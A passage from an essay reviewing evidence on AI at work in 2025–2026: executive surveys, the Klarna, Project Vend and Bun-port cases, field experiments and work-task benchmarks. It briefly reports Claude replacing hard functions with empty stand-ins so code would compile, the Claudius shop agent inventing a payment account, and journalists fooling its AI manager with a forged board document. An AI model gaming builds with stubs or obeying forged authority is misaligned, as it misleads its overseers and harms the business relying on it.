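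The same study found more encouraging results on breadth. The systems covered 26 fields, including finance, health care and human resources, and 14 of the 20 teams interviewed used a general model without training it further on their own data. Two of those teams said the model already met their needs. So the same few models were useful in many kinds of business without separate training for each customer. However, some engineers divided the work into more than twenty subtasks, and others spent months collecting and labelling examples to test the agent on. This is decent evidence that one model can contribute to many kinds of work once people have broken the work down for it, but weak evidence of transfer.

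The teams that named their models were using systems such as Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since surpassed. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey with the models of 2026. Pan and colleagues are working on direct audits of deployed systems, which would be more useful than repeating the survey because they would not depend on builders' descriptions. Better models may not extend the limits by much. Pan and colleagues think teams could deliberately keep human checks, and some teams kept old models running because a newer one broke their agent.

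### What executives report

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 managers in 97 countries, conducted for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling agents, meaning it had gone beyond pilots in at least one part of the business, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent.

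A company counts as scaling agents even if it does so in only one department. When McKinsey asked about each business function separately, no more than about 12 per cent of respondents reported scaling agents in any one function. The shares were highest in IT, knowledge management and software engineering.

Only 37 per cent of respondents credited AI with any effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as in 2025. About 6 per cent credited it with at least 5 per cent of earnings and described its value as significant. Yet 80 per cent said AI had made them personally more productive.

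The gap between 80 and 37 per cent could have ordinary explanations even if AI works. An employee who finishes a report an hour early does not raise profits unless the firm has a use for the hour. Firms also have to pay for the AI, and a fifth of respondents said that operating costs had made their organisation limit its use. No company's accounts list profit due to AI, so to answer the question, executives had to estimate what profits would have been without it, and many may have had no idea.

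McKinsey's figures give some reason to doubt executives' judgment. In 2025, 32 per cent expected AI to shrink their workforce over the following year, but in 2026, 14 per cent reported that it had. Executives who overestimated AI's effect on jobs by a factor of two may also misjudge its effect on profits, although people may be better at reporting what has already happened than at forecasting.

Tinkoff and colleagues also find that nearly three-quarters of the most successful 6 per cent had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. They conclude that companies need to transform themselves to profit from AI. But McKinsey sells help with such transformations, and the successful group contains only 92 respondents. The causation could also easily run the other way, because a firm that already earns a lot from AI has more reason, and more money, to reorganise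 around it.

### A study of successes

Between August 2025 and February 2026, Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson interviewed managers responsible for 51 AI deployments at 41 organisations for *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (2026). They deliberately chose only successful projects, in which the system had been in regular use for at least three months and had brought a measurable benefit.

The study, from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, is a good source on what successful deployments required. One logistics company receives more than 100,000 repair invoices a year by email, fax and telephone, and had seven people working on them full time. Before AI could take over, the staff had to weed out many redundant invoice templates. Experts then reviewed thousands of the system's outputs on top of their normal jobs, explaining each mistake, while the company's president checked on progress every week.

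When Pereira and colleagues asked what had been hardest, 77 per cent of the answers concerned managing change, data quality or redesigning processes. They write in their foreword that the difference between fast and slow projects "was never the AI model. It was always the organization." Their sample cannot support that claim, because all 51 projects in it had succeeded, which excludes any that failed because the model was too weak. They also report that the choice of model made no difference in 42 per cent of the deployments, which implies that it made at least some difference in the rest. Where any of several models would have worked, a project's success is little evidence of what the best model can do.

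Systems that handled at least 80 per cent of cases alone and passed the rest to people had a median productivity gain of 71 per cent. Where a person approved the AI's work, the median gain was 30 per cent. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may have been doing different tasks, and managers presumably gave the most freedom to systems that were already making few mistakes. The difference is therefore weak evidence that the builders in Pan's survey should remove their step limits.

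In 61 per cent of these successful projects, the organisation had failed with AI at least once before. The failure rate therefore differs greatly depending on whether it is measured by project or by firm. If every firm failed once and then succeeded, half of all projects would have failed, but every firm would have a successful one.

### The claim that 95 per cent of pilots fail

The most quoted failure rate comes from *The GenAI Divide*, which Aditya Challapally and three colleagues published in July 2025 for NANDA, an initiative that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Newspapers reported their finding as 95 per cent of corporate AI pilots bringing no return. Challapally and colleagues had interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 AI projects that companies had made public. They estimated what share of organisations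 had reached each stage with two types of product:

| Share of organisations that had | General chatbots | Tools built for a specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Run a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Implemented them successfully | 40% | 5% |

The 95 per cent includes every organisation that did not succeed with a task-specific tool, even the 40 per cent that had never looked at one and another 40 per cent that looked but ran no pilot. Among organisations that did run a pilot, 75 per cent failed (15 in 20). For general chatbots, the failure rate for pilots was 20 per cent (10 in 50).

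The definition of "success" was also demanding and rather vague. Users or executives had to say that the tool had made a marked and sustained difference to productivity or profit. A project did not count as a success if it helped only a little or if nobody had measured its effect. Challapally and colleagues said their figures were only directionally accurate, since they relied on interviews instead of company accounts.

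They blamed the failures mainly on tools that did not remember feedback or adapt to the firm, which is close to Patel's complaint about on-the-job learning. But NANDA develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents, and the report recommended such systems as the remedy. Weak models are an unlikely explanation, because the table shows that chatbots did far better than task-specific tools, which vendors often built on the same models. Chatbots did better partly because they are easier to count as successes. Employees can use a chatbot for whatever it does well, while a claims-processing tool succeeds only if it can process claims.

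### What a single case can prove

All of these studies rely on what people chose to tell researchers, and none compares the firms with similar firms that did not use AI. Companies are more eager to describe projects that worked than projects that failed, and suppliers even more so. Case reports from individual companies have the same faults, often to a greater degree, so collecting more of them will not show how often AI succeeds.

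But a case can prove that something is possible. One well-documented success refutes the claim that no AI system can do a certain kind of work, even if a hundred firms have failed without reporting it. We need to know only that the result was real and that the AI, not the people around it, did the disputed part. A failure proves less, because the same model might have succeeded with better tools or instructions. It also goes out of date when a better model appears, whereas a success remains proof of what AI can do.

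### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, introduced a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. After a month, it announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, or two-thirds of its customer-service chats, in more than 35 languages. Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25 per cent, and that the time to resolve a problem had dropped from eleven minutes to under two.

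We can check the figure of 700 agents against Klarna's other numbers. If an agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents work 6.7 million minutes, or about three minutes for each of the 2.3 million chats. At eleven minutes each, the chats would have occupied more than 2,600 agents. Klarna's staff may have handled three or four chats at once, as chat agents often do. Otherwise, the assistant must have been taking mostly short chats, and comparing its two minutes per chat with the earlier eleven was unfair to the human agents. Equal customer satisfaction would also be less impressive if the assistant got the easy questions.

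In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with lower quality. It began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Klarna kept the assistant, however, and in November 2025 said it was doing the work of 853 agents. The many commentators who presented the renewed hiring as the collapse of the experiment were wrong.

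The case is solid evidence that the language models of 2024 could handle large numbers of routine enquiries in dozens of languages, which would have been remarkable a few years earlier. But the work was all of one kind, and mostly just Klarna's rules and products were new to the system. The assistant's success in two-thirds of chats was a poor guide to the remaining third, and Klarna learned how much those chats mattered only after cutting back on the staff who handled them. All the figures come from Klarna, which published the first set before it listed its shares in September 2025, while it had good reason to look advanced to investors.

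### Project Vend

Running a shop involves more varied tasks than staffing a help desk. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to decide what to stock, find suppliers, set prices, deal with customers and avoid bankruptcy. Willison's *Project Vend* reprinted some of its instructions, which named it as the shop's owner and told it to make a profit. Claudius could search the web, keep notes and message customers on the office chat system, but people did the physical work.

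Claudius lost money. According to Particle News, this was partly because it repeatedly set the wrong prices, invented a payment account and bought tungsten cubes that it sold at a loss. On 1 April it insisted that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer, and sent alarmed messages to the building's security staff. Anthropic could not explain why this behaviour started or why it stopped.

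Few of these errors seem to come from a lack of knowledge, since Claude could have explained profit margins if asked. Anthropic blamed most of the failures on inadequate tools and on training that had made the model too eager to please. Willingness to help is useful in a chatbot, but in the shop it led Claudius to give customers the discounts they asked for.

The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, tested that diagnosis. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had a customer database, a web browser and a way to collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also gave it a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, to pressure it to perform. According to The Decoder, discounts fell by about 80 per cent, giveaways halved and the shop became profitable.

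That is real progress in less than a year, but we can't say how much of it came from the model, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the management at the same time. Other weaknesses remained. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also confused choosing a name for its AI manager with electing a new manager, and nearly gave the job to a member of staff.

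Journalists at the Wall Street Journal ran their own Claudius shop and tried to make it fail. They produced a fake document in which the company's board suspended the powers of Claudius's AI manager and stopped all sales for profit. The manager accepted the document after some discussion with Claudius, and everything in the shop became free. Most shops have less hostile customers, but any business that sells to the public will meet a few people who try to deceive it, and a single successful deception can wipe out the gains from a month of competent purchasing.

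Project Vend is more relevant to general capability than Klarna's assistant, because a single agent had to do many different tasks and its mistakes had later consequences. It showed that an AI of late 2025 could keep a tiny shop going with human help. Newer models may not repeat its failures. Mollick's trial of Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't show whether they would, because he stopped the business before it had any customers.

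### The port of Bun

The most impressive of the three cases is also the narrowest. Bun runs software written in JavaScript and has 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused a long series of leaks and crashes. Another language, Rust, prevents many of these mistakes automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he translated all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in eleven days in May, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier, so Sumner was testing his employer's model.

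He first spent about three hours with Claude working out how patterns in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. After a trial on three files, he ran the system on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a piece of code, and two others checked it for faults, seeing only the proposed change and assuming it was wrong.

Within two minutes, the copies of Claude were interfering with one another's work by issuing conflicting commands to the version control system. Later, when Sumner wanted every part to compile, Claude replaced some troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. The machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times. When Claude produced bad code, Sumner changed the instructions that had led to it and seldom corrected the code by hand. He watched the output for such problems for most of the eleven days, so Claude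 did the translation but did not manage the project.

The evidence that the translation worked is much better than in most company stories. Bun already had more than 60,000 automated tests, which make over a million individual checks and were written in a language that the translation did not affect. Two days after the full tests first ran, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23, and on 14 May the new version passed on all six platforms that Bun supports. Sumner says that nobody deleted or skipped a test.

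Outsiders could also check the result. Prisma, a company that hosts other people's programs, had been struggling with memory leaks in Bun and ran the same test on the old and new versions. The old version's memory use passed the 900-megabyte warning threshold after about 96 rounds, while the new version's stayed near 118 megabytes for 4,096 rounds. A connection fault that had regularly frozen Prisma's databases also disappeared. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, which confirmed that Anthropic was already distributing the translated program to its users. Sumner's team released the stable version, *Bun 1.4* (2026), on 20 August.

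Although the new program passed every test, by July Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, all since repaired. In one, Claude had put in a temporary number and never replaced it, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some large projects hit the limit. Most of the faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

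Some programmers objected that nobody could have properly read a million-line change in so short a time. Sumner says he read a lot of it himself and checked that the AI reviewers were catching errors. Lockyer (2026) reported in *yt-dlp deprecates Bun support after the Rust rewrite* that the maintainers of yt-dlp, a popular video downloader, had deprecated their support for Bun, a step that usually comes before dropping it. One reason was that they considered the rewrite "vibe coded", meaning that people had accepted AI-written code without understanding it. That is a reasonable worry about relying on Bun, but it doesn't show that Claude failed to translate it.

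Nobody had translated Bun into Rust before, so the model had no answer to copy, and the job was unusually large. But the old code specified exactly what the new code had to do, and the tests repeatedly showed where it fell short. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, lists what another team would need to repeat the rewrite: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work. Few jobs outside programming have anything like those tests. Claudius, for example, had no test to catch it pricing a tungsten cube too low.

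Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices, or 31 cents per line of the original. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, but this is an informed guess because no one tried it that way. He says Bun could never have stopped other development for that long, and without AI the team would have kept fixing the bugs one at a time. The AI therefore didn't replace a year's work by three engineers, and a study of payrolls would have found no effect.

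## Field experiments and measured output at work

Any claim about what AI adds to a job involves a guess like Sumner's about the three engineers, because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. A field experiment replaces that guess with a comparison group of similar people working without AI, or similar tasks done without it, over the same period.

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't isn't enough to measure its effect on output, because the groups may already differ. He, Agarwal and colleagues found in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) that early adopters at one software company had been outproducing their colleagues by nearly two standard deviations before they started using AI. In a simple comparison, that gap would have looked like an effect of AI. Assigning AI by lottery spreads talent, enthusiasm and easy assignments about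 evenly across both groups, so a difference too large for chance must come from the AI.

Random assignment does not remove every bias. Researchers usually run the experiment within one firm and one occupation, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The firm also tends to offer a job in which it expects AI to be useful, so selection bias remains even though workers are assigned at random.

### Helping a worker and replacing one

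Nearly all of these studies estimate the same quantity:

gain from AI = output of a person with AI − output of the same kind of person without AI

This formula leaves out the AI's output when it works alone, which can be very different from the gain. Suppose an accountant answers 90 of 100 tax questions correctly, and an AI system working alone also gets 90 right. If they miss the same ten, the accountant gains nothing from the AI, although it could have taken the test for her. A search tool that finds the right paragraph of the tax code can't answer any of the questions itself, but it might raise her score to 97. The size of the gain therefore doesn't show how capable a system is on its own.

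To learn whether AI can replace a worker, researchers need a third group in which the AI works alone. The Decoder describes a test by METR that comes close. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR had six AI models work independently on a version that people had already optimised heavily, and the models made only small contributions. People had already found the easy improvements. By METR's very uncertain estimate, each further one per cent had taken them roughly 16 hours. The result is compatible with many researchers finding the same kind of model extremely useful as an assistant.

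### Support agents and consultants

The best-known early study, *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2023), followed 5,179 customer-support agents at a large software company that introduced an AI assistant in 2020 and 2021. The assistant, built on a version of GPT-3, read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore. The company gave agents access in different months rather than randomising it, and the researchers compared those who had the assistant with those still waiting. The comparison is fair only if the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate.

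Agents with the assistant resolved 14 per cent more issues an hour. The gain was 34 per cent for the newest and least skilled agents, and close to zero for the most experienced. In the version published in 2025, the quality of the best agents' work fell slightly. The assistant was trained on the company's own chats, with extra weight on those of its top performers, so it was probably passing their habits on to beginners. Agents who had used it stayed faster when a fault took it offline, which shows that they had learned something lasting, though the study gives no reason to think the assistant had too.

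The result is good evidence that a model that is weak by today's standards could help with real work. But the company had used its own data to prepare the model for one job, so the gain is little evidence of how well it would have done in another department.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues tested breadth more directly in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson in using it. One set of 18 tasks involved developing and launching a new shoe. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12 per cent more of these tasks, worked 25 per cent faster, and produced work that graders rated more than 40 per cent better.

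The other assignment was a business case in which the figures in a spreadsheet suggested one conclusion but a careful reading of interviews suggested another. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with about 70 per cent of those who used GPT-4 and about 60 per cent of those who used it after the lesson. Both assignments were ordinary consulting work, and the consultants evidently could not tell that one was beyond the model's abilities.

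The researchers designed the business case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The result shows that GPT-4's abilities had gaps that professionals could not see, but one hand-picked case cannot show how common such gaps were. The drop in correct answers reflects the consultants' misplaced trust as well as the model's weakness, since anyone who ignored GPT-4 would presumably have done as well as the people without it. Models have improved enormously since then and may well solve the case. The design is still good, because most experiments include only tasks on which somebody expects AI to help.

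### Developers who were slower than they thought

AI also helped programmers in early trials. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three randomised experiments covering 4,867 developers, some of whom got a tool that suggests the next lines of code. Those with the tool completed 26 per cent more tasks. The standard error was 10 points, so the true gain could plausibly have been from 6 to 46 per cent. Less experienced developers gained more.

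*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with much more experienced people. Sixteen developers brought 246 tasks from mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut the time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

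At the measured slowdown, a job that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it. The developers' estimate implies that they thought the same job would have taken about 149 minutes without AI, so they overestimated the time they would have needed alone by about half, even on projects they knew intimately. This is a reason to be wary of the claim by 80 per cent of McKinsey's respondents that AI had made them more productive. The slowdown itself is much less certain than the misjudgment, because its confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent and it was measured in a small group of experts working on familiar code, where an assistant has the least to add.

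In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that those ten now took about 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new developers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

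METR does not trust these numbers, mainly because people no longer wanted to work without AI. More developers refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did said they had held back some tasks because random assignment might forbid them to use AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

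Suppose every task takes a developer ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for half of the tasks but makes no difference to the rest. AI saves the developer 25 per cent of their time overall. But if the developer submits only the tasks on which AI makes no difference, even a perfectly randomised trial will show no time saved.

One developer also finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI, and some worked on something else while an agent was running, which makes their hours hard to count. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that seems right. The refusals to work without AI for $50 an hour suggest that developers find it useful, but the first trial found that such beliefs can be badly wrong.

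Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May estimated that AI increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by a factor of 3. For March 2025, they recalled an increase in value by a factor of 1.3. METR was timing other developers at that time, and those developers believed AI made them faster when it did not.

### A company that doubled its output of code

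He and colleagues avoid both self-reports and recruitment by using a company's records. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within twelve months by using AI. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review before they become part of the product. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

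The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. But AI need not have caused all of this. Nobody assigned the tools at random, and the whole company was changing at the same time. The estimate depends on what the researchers compare:

| Comparison | Estimated multiple |
|---|---|
| April 2026 with early 2025 | 2.09 |
| Each developer with their own past | 1.72 |
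| The same, after removing changes that affected everyone in a given month | 1.46 |
| Adopters only with people who had not adopted yet | 1.14 to 1.18 |

He and colleagues prefer 1.46. The estimate in the last row is probably too low, because it averages over short and long periods of use and treats the steep rise of early 2026 as a general trend, when much of that rise may have come from AI. But one of the two estimates behind it is not statistically significant and the other is only barely suggestive, so the size of the effect remains in doubt.

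The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than the total, so developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Meanwhile, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month.

Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI, and had roughly doubled after nine months on the tools. Better models could explain this growth, since three were released during the study. He and colleagues marked the three release dates in their statistical model, then added a fictitious release in August 2025. The fictitious release seemed to raise output as much as the real ones, so the dates were only picking up the general upward trend. The growth could therefore come from better models, or from people learning which tasks to give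 the AI and how to ask. As with the support agents, it is not evidence that the AI learned on the job.

Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The slowdown that Becker and colleagues found was also in mature projects. Old code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, which would fit Patel's view that models lack what employees pick up on the job. But the newer projects also used more modern programming languages, so age may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, the same developers at the same firm got very different results from AI, so "good at programming" is too coarse a description of what the system can do.

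### From code to product

More code is not the same as more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at each stage between the two for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year would have been using AI privately. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work unattended produced these multiples of their expected output:

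| Stage | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, and releases rose by 30 per cent. Lines of code increased by a far larger percentage than files, but this gap is the least interesting, since AI can write a hundred lines where a person would write ten. The gap between the increases in pull requests and releases matters more, because people have to review the changes and decide when a product is ready.

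Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. Elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other, and 0.25 is low. In a simple version of their model with two equally weighted inputs, where code and human effort both start at 1 and only code grows, output is:

output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3)

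Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21 per cent, but an infinite amount would raise it by only 26 per cent. This is the bottleneck argument of Kremer's O-ring theory again, with its strength estimated from real projects.

The bottleneck can be the AI or the organisation, depending on the stage. In code review, it seems to be at least partly the organisation. At He's company the number of pull requests tripled while the pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that got an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This may mean that people had been checking more than they needed to, but reversals are a crude measure, and poor code can take years to cause problems.

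Choosing what to build is harder to hand over to AI than coding. Someone replying online to an essay by METR's Thomas Kwa wrote that AI made it easier to test product ideas in code, but that good ideas came about as often as before. An AI system that matched a good product manager would also help come up with good ideas. The published figures can't show whether current systems lack this ability or firms haven't asked them to use it.

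Some of the loss has other causes. Demirer and colleagues found more new products across four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, but no rise in total use during the products' first three months. Many of the new products had almost no users. They may be bad, or people may have no time for more apps, which better programming would not change. Releases are also an imperfect count, because one release can contain three times as many improvements as the last. The 30 per cent figure is therefore a poor measure of how well AI writes code. It is better evidence that the AI of early 2026 was speeding up one part of software work rather than running all of it.

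### Research at Anthropic

AI developers are the firms best placed to benefit from AI. Anthropic reported that its contributors were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, Kwa worked out what this might mean for research. When code becomes cheap, researchers write more of it, so output of code rises by more than output of research. In the simplest version of his model:

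gain per researcher = 8^β

where β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. If it took half, the gain is about 2.8 times, and if it took a quarter, about 1.7 times. Kwa's fuller formula lets the elasticity between coding and other work vary, but the answer changes surprisingly little. With coding at half the time, it stays between about 2.5 and 2.9 for elasticities from 0.25 to 2. The model assumes that researchers divide their time optimally and that the extra code is as useful as the old. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

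The METR assessment that helped to change Patel's forecast measured the pace of progress. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

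The main public evidence for an acceleration is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. On that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI.

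This before-and-after comparison had no random assignment and no similar company working without Claude, so the evidence that AI caused the acceleration is much weaker than the evidence that the acceleration happened. The index also consists of tasks with checkable answers. Readers can't examine most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic was about to sell shares and might have welcomed a high figure. But METR thought the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

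In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them work about 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought. Even if every employee did work 12 times as fast, the company as a whole would not, because experiments would still need computing time and someone would still have to decide which ones to run.

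Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that METR had found AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model, in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). So AI may have roughly doubled the pace of one of the most demanding kinds of work without being able to replace the people who do it. The doubling matters most for forecasts of future AI, but the continued need for those people matters at least as much when assessing the claim that AGI has arrived.

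### A trial of transfer

None of these studies tested whether a system can take on a new kind of work without preparation. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning kinds of work, instead of people, either to the system as sold or to the same system after engineers had spent a month adapting it. Each job would be unfamiliar to the system, such as cataloguing a museum's storeroom or scheduling a ferry service. People new to the work would again provide the baseline, and graders would not know who or what had done each task. The difference in performance between the two versions of the system would show how much the engineers had contributed.

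A trial comparing two versions of an AI system would need to be large. To distinguish a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 70 per cent, with the customary 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, each version needs about 350 independent tasks. But tasks from the same job are not independent, because a system that handles ferry timetables badly will fail many ferry tasks. With 20 tasks from each job and a correlation of 0.2 between their results, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, to about 1,700 tasks from 85 jobs for each version. Adding more tasks from the same job would provide very little extra information.

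The consultants' business case came closest to testing general capability. The researchers randomly assigned access to an unmodified GPT-4, and nobody had prepared it for the case. But a consultant was always responsible for the answer, and the researchers had chosen the case because the model would fail at it. METR's speedrun test let the models work alone, but their task was training language models, the subject their developers know best.

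## Tests built from paid professional work

Researchers can test what AI can do alone by giving it assignments that professionals have already done and asking people to compare the results. Nobody corrects the AI's mistakes, as a worker might in a field experiment, and one test can cover dozens of occupations. But the scores depend heavily on which assignments the researchers choose. Early in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71 per cent of tasks in one such test and on 2.5 per cent in another.

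### Office documents from 44 occupations

The higher score comes from GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025. OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. It then had professionals write 30 tasks for each occupation. These professionals had at least four years' experience in their fields, and 14 on average, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*.

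The model receives a prompt, sometimes with reference files, and returns a document, a spreadsheet or an email. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a price list and look up the World Health Organization standards that apply. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison of three such tests for the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI gave its own models web search and a tool for running code, and ran Claude through the ordinary Claude website.

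Experts then compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and rate it better, as good or worse. This takes about an hour per task, according to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*. At the launch, Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals. Across all the models tested, AI lost mainly because of poor formatting and missed instructions, not invented facts. OpenAI's own models had gone from winning about 10 per cent of comparisons to 35 per cent in a year.

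By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent, with 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties. The ordinary GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, had 50 per cent wins and 21 per cent ties. The gap between the two models is therefore three points if ties count and ten if they don't. Brand and Burnham prefer to count ties, because some professionals' answers leave little room for improvement.

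Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of OpenAI's GDPval, called GDPval-AA, and people easily confuse the two sets of results. GDPval-AA uses only the 220 tasks OpenAI made public, and another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, compares the outputs of two models at a time. Each model gets an Elo rating, like a chess player's, that reflects how often it beats the others. The comparison includes no work by professionals, so a model could beat every other model and still do worse than people on every task. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 scored well above GPT-5.2 on GDPval-AA. That is a reason to think Opus might have passed 74 per cent on OpenAI's version, but Brand and Burnham could not convert one score into the other.

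OpenAI has since moved to an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this version. Without either model's score, readers can't tell whether Astra improved from 50 to 56.2 per cent or from 90 to 96.2.

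### Finding the right file

GDPval tasks give the model exactly the material it needs, while APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, tests whether a model can find the relevant material among irrelevant files. Its 480 tasks come from investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, and would take these professionals about two hours each. In one, the model must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. The file system contains documents about the breach, but also another client's files and privacy laws from outside Europe.

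The model has no web access but has 79 tools, including one just for editing a document's footer. Brand and Burnham suspect that these tools make models look weaker than they are, because many of the tools only wrap standard programming libraries that a model could use directly. About nine in ten answers are text, which an AI judge checks against a list of facts that a correct answer must contain. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had the best score, at 30 per cent.

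That figure is old for a field in which developers release new models every few weeks. The task writers also revised the tasks, with help from AI models, to make them harder for AI, so the figure does not estimate how much of a banker's work AI could do. It is still useful for comparing models tested on the same tasks.

### Projects bought from freelancers

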